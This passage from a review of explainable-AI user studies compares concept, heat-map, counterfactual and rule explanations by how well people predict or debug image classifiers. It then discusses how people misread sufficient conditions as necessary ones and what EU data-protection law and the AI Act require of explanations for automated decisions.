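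| Explanation | Wolves, Fel | Wolves, Geng | Foxes, Fel | Foxes, Geng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | not tested | 0.90 | not tested |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | not tested | 1.25 | not tested | 0.98 |

In Fel and colleagues' study, CRAFT did better than every heat map on the wolves. The full version of CRAFT shows people concepts along with heat maps of where each concept appears. With the concepts alone, the utility was 1.38, close to Grad-CAM's 1.34, so most of the gain came from showing people both. The scores for the other heat maps are identical to Colin and colleagues', which suggests that Fel and colleagues reused them instead of randomly assigning new participants to concepts or heat maps.

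In Geng and colleagues' study, people predicted the wolf classifier's outputs less accurately with CRAFT than with no explanation. The images differed from those in the earlier study, and people without explanations were already right about 68% of the time, compared with 62% in the earlier study. These differences might explain part of the fall in CRAFT's score from 1.53 to 0.89, but they don't obviously explain all of it. In both studies, the researchers' own method did best on the wolves, so a replication by independent researchers would be valuable. Geng and colleagues' participants saw highlighted images rather than logical rules, so the result is evidence about VisionLogic's concepts but not about whether people can use its formulas.

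The two studies agree about the foxes. No concept method helped people more than having no explanation. This casts some doubt on Colin and colleagues' suggestion, because concepts are supposed to supply the information that heat maps lack. Either these concepts didn't capture the relevant property, or the heat maps failed for some reason other than lacking that information.

### Finding a planted bias

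Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, designed a harder test. They generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differed mainly in the position of their legs. They trained a network on pictures in which colour and block shape were also related to the species. They then changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the network relied mainly on the legs, then on colour and then on shape.

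The study assigned 240 people to three groups and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the network's score. Another saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step so that the score changes. The third saw concepts found by an algorithm, with the matching regions highlighted. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

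| Correct answers | Plain grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, which left participants unsure whether it meant colour, shape or posture. In the wolf task, by contrast, the snow and the animal were in different parts of the picture, which may be one reason CRAFT helped in Fel and colleagues' study.

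Sixt and colleagues deliberately chose overlapping attributes that this kind of concept would handle poorly, and the concepts they showed people correlated only weakly with the network's score, so the study doesn't show that all concepts are harmful. Its results do show that researchers should compare an explanation with simply letting people look at the model's inputs and outputs. The counterfactuals were far more elaborate than the grid but not significantly better overall. They revealed the colour bias more reliably, but slight changes in the background led some people to think that the background mattered.

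In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model to be fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so asking people whether they would deploy a model is a poor test of whether they have noticed its bias.

### Concepts as advice to a decision-maker

In the original tests of concept bottleneck models, researchers used the true labels to simulate users' corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked people to make the corrections. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on seven of them. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with suggestions from either an accurate or an inaccurate model.

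In blackjack, seeing the concepts behind a suggestion, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the inaccurate one. The paper's abstract reports no significant gain in accuracy, but its results section gives a p-value of 0.042 for seeing concepts compared with seeing no explanation. The evidence of a benefit is weak because each group had only about 13 people and the test was one-sided.

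The doctors' corrections had much less effect than the simulated ones. Only 14 of their 93 corrections changed the model's diagnosis. The concept scores generally became more accurate or stayed about the same, but the diagnoses mostly didn't improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gave little weight to the concepts people chose to correct. A doctor may reasonably expect that correcting an important symptom will change the diagnosis, but the model's head may hardly use that symptom.

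The study also compared a display of concepts and sliders with the same display plus saliency maps. Doctors who had the maps were right 81.7% of the time, and those who didn't were right 75.0% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant with so few doctors, so the study doesn't show whether the maps help.

On images where the doctors made no corrections, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images in the study. Where they did make corrections, they had agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections help people trust the model to the right degree. But doctors may have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

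People seem to notice when a model gets concepts wrong. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants' odds of correcting a concept were about five times as high when the model had detected the concepts wrongly. Noticing an error helps only if correcting it has the right effect on the decision.

### Precision and readability

Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between an explanation's completeness and how easily people can understand it. A list of all the network's weights describes the model completely, but people can't make sense of it, while an approximation short enough to understand may be wrong.

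*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) measured part of this trade-off with 125 online participants. Three groups saw explanations for four kinds of scene, such as a bathroom, each written as a weighted sum of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph, and a program added up the weights to score each kind of scene. A fourth group saw only example images that the model had put in each class.

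| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | not asked | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation would give the model's output if someone ticked the same concepts as in the dataset's labels, and the program did the arithmetic. So people failed to get above 65% with concepts because they ticked different ones from those in the labels. Longer lists took more time and led to more of these differences, without improving the predictions. An explanation can match the model perfectly on the dataset's labels and still fail when people have to identify the concepts themselves.

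When the researchers showed participants how accuracy rose with the number of concepts, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend fewer than 32. That limit reflects participants' preferences, and their recognition had already dropped with far fewer concepts. Developers debugging a model might accept more, but the bird model's 112 concepts far exceed the recommendation, as do proven explanations that hold more than a hundred pixels fixed.

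People can struggle with an explanation even when they have only a few parts of it to judge. ProtoTree needs at most ten yes-or-no decisions to classify a bird, but pilot participants in *HIVE* found this overwhelming. The researchers therefore showed participants the model's decisions up to the last two steps and asked them to make only those two. Participants still identified the right species only about a third of the time.

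The studies disagree about how much simplicity helps. Colin and colleagues estimated how complex heat maps were from how well their image files compressed. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for the wolf images, but the results for the leaf images were inconclusive. In Fel and colleagues' study, adding a heat map to the concepts made the explanation longer but also more useful. Extra detail can help if it answers a question the user still has.

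### Reading formulas

A formula with three conditions looks much easier to use than 32 concept scores. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019), which reviews experiments on decision tables, trees and rules, reports a finding that people can readily interpret a model that uses no more than seven pieces of information. This rule of thumb is useful, but it doesn't distinguish between easy and hard formulas of the same length. For example, "not (snow and not (trees or ears))" takes more work to understand than "snow and trees and ears", although both have three conditions.

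*STL* (2023) tested whether people could check what a formal specification permits. The specifications used temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic and can describe how a robot should behave over time. Participants, some with training in formal methods and some without, judged whether a system that obeyed the formulas would stay safe and reach its goal. The researchers conclude that these specifications are not inherently interpretable and that the trained participants were overconfident about how well people can interpret them.

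Formulas about one decision are usually simpler because they don't involve time. But the study still undermines the assumption that people will understand an explanation if its meaning is mathematically exact. An overconfident expert is also unlikely to notice that a check has failed.

Some evidence favours rules. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists one in which people understood a model better with Anchors than with LIME. Anchors gives an if-then rule under which the model's output is meant to stay the same on nearly all similar inputs, so it resembles an abductive explanation without the proof. In another listed study, rules and examples both helped people make decisions, with no significant difference between them.

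There seems to be no published user study of abductive explanations. The case for giving them to people therefore rests on their guarantee and on experiments with other kinds of rule. A useful experiment would compare one proven explanation, a full list of them and a contrastive explanation by asking people what the model would do if particular features changed.

### Reading "enough" as "needed"

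Such an experiment should look for one mistake in particular. Suppose someone reads that snow and trees guarantee the output "wolf" in the toy classifier. They could easily conclude that without the trees the output would be "not wolf". But the explanation supports only

if there is snow and there are trees, the output is "wolf"

and not

if there is no snow or there are no trees, the output is "not wolf".

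A photograph with snow and pointed ears but no trees refutes the second statement. In everyday speech, "because of the trees" often implies that the trees made the difference, so even people who know some logic can easily make this mistake.

People who make this mistake might score higher on the usual prediction test than people who read the explanation correctly. Someone who reads "snow and trees" as the complete rule predicts the toy classifier correctly on seven of the eight rows in its truth table. A careful reader knows that the explanation covers only the two rows with both snow and trees. If they guess at random on the other six, they will get five of the eight right on average. To catch the misreading, a researcher would have to ask specifically about the photograph with snow and ears, or let people answer "can't tell".

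The same mistake could lead a loan applicant to waste time and money. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a low income and two missed payments are together sufficient for rejection. The applicant repairs their payment record, applies again and is still rejected, because a low income and a short employment history are also sufficient. The first explanation was correct, but it didn't identify the changes needed for approval.

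A contrastive explanation fits that question better. It also needs careful wording, because not every change to the features it names will work. People may also find this kind of explanation harder to understand. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), medical experts rated counterfactual arguments as less comprehensible than arguments based on feature attribution. But Sixt and colleagues' participants found the colour bias more often with counterfactual pictures. These results are compatible, because the first study measured how clear the explanations seemed and the second measured what people learned from them.

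### What European law asks for

The EU's highest court has considered what explanation people should get when they lose out because of an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the Vienna court handling the dispute thought this included the mathematical formula behind the score.

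In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court also saw value in telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. According to the court's press release, the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

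A company can't avoid this simply by claiming a trade secret. If it believes the information is protected, it has to give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The ruling doesn't require any particular explainable AI method. A short rule about income and debts isn't obviously the kind of "complex" formula the court had in mind. But a rule extracted from a model's behaviour may not describe the procedure the company actually applied, and an applicant can't learn from one sufficient condition what change would have helped. A faithful account of the data used, together with a contrastive explanation, is closer to what the court described.

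Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers certain decisions that organisations base on high-risk systems and that seriously affect people. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

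The EU has amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported that day. According to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments postpone sections 1 to 3 of chapter III to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 still appears to govern it, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. A rejected borrower can invoke the data-protection ruling now, but may not be able to use Article 86 effectively until December 2027.
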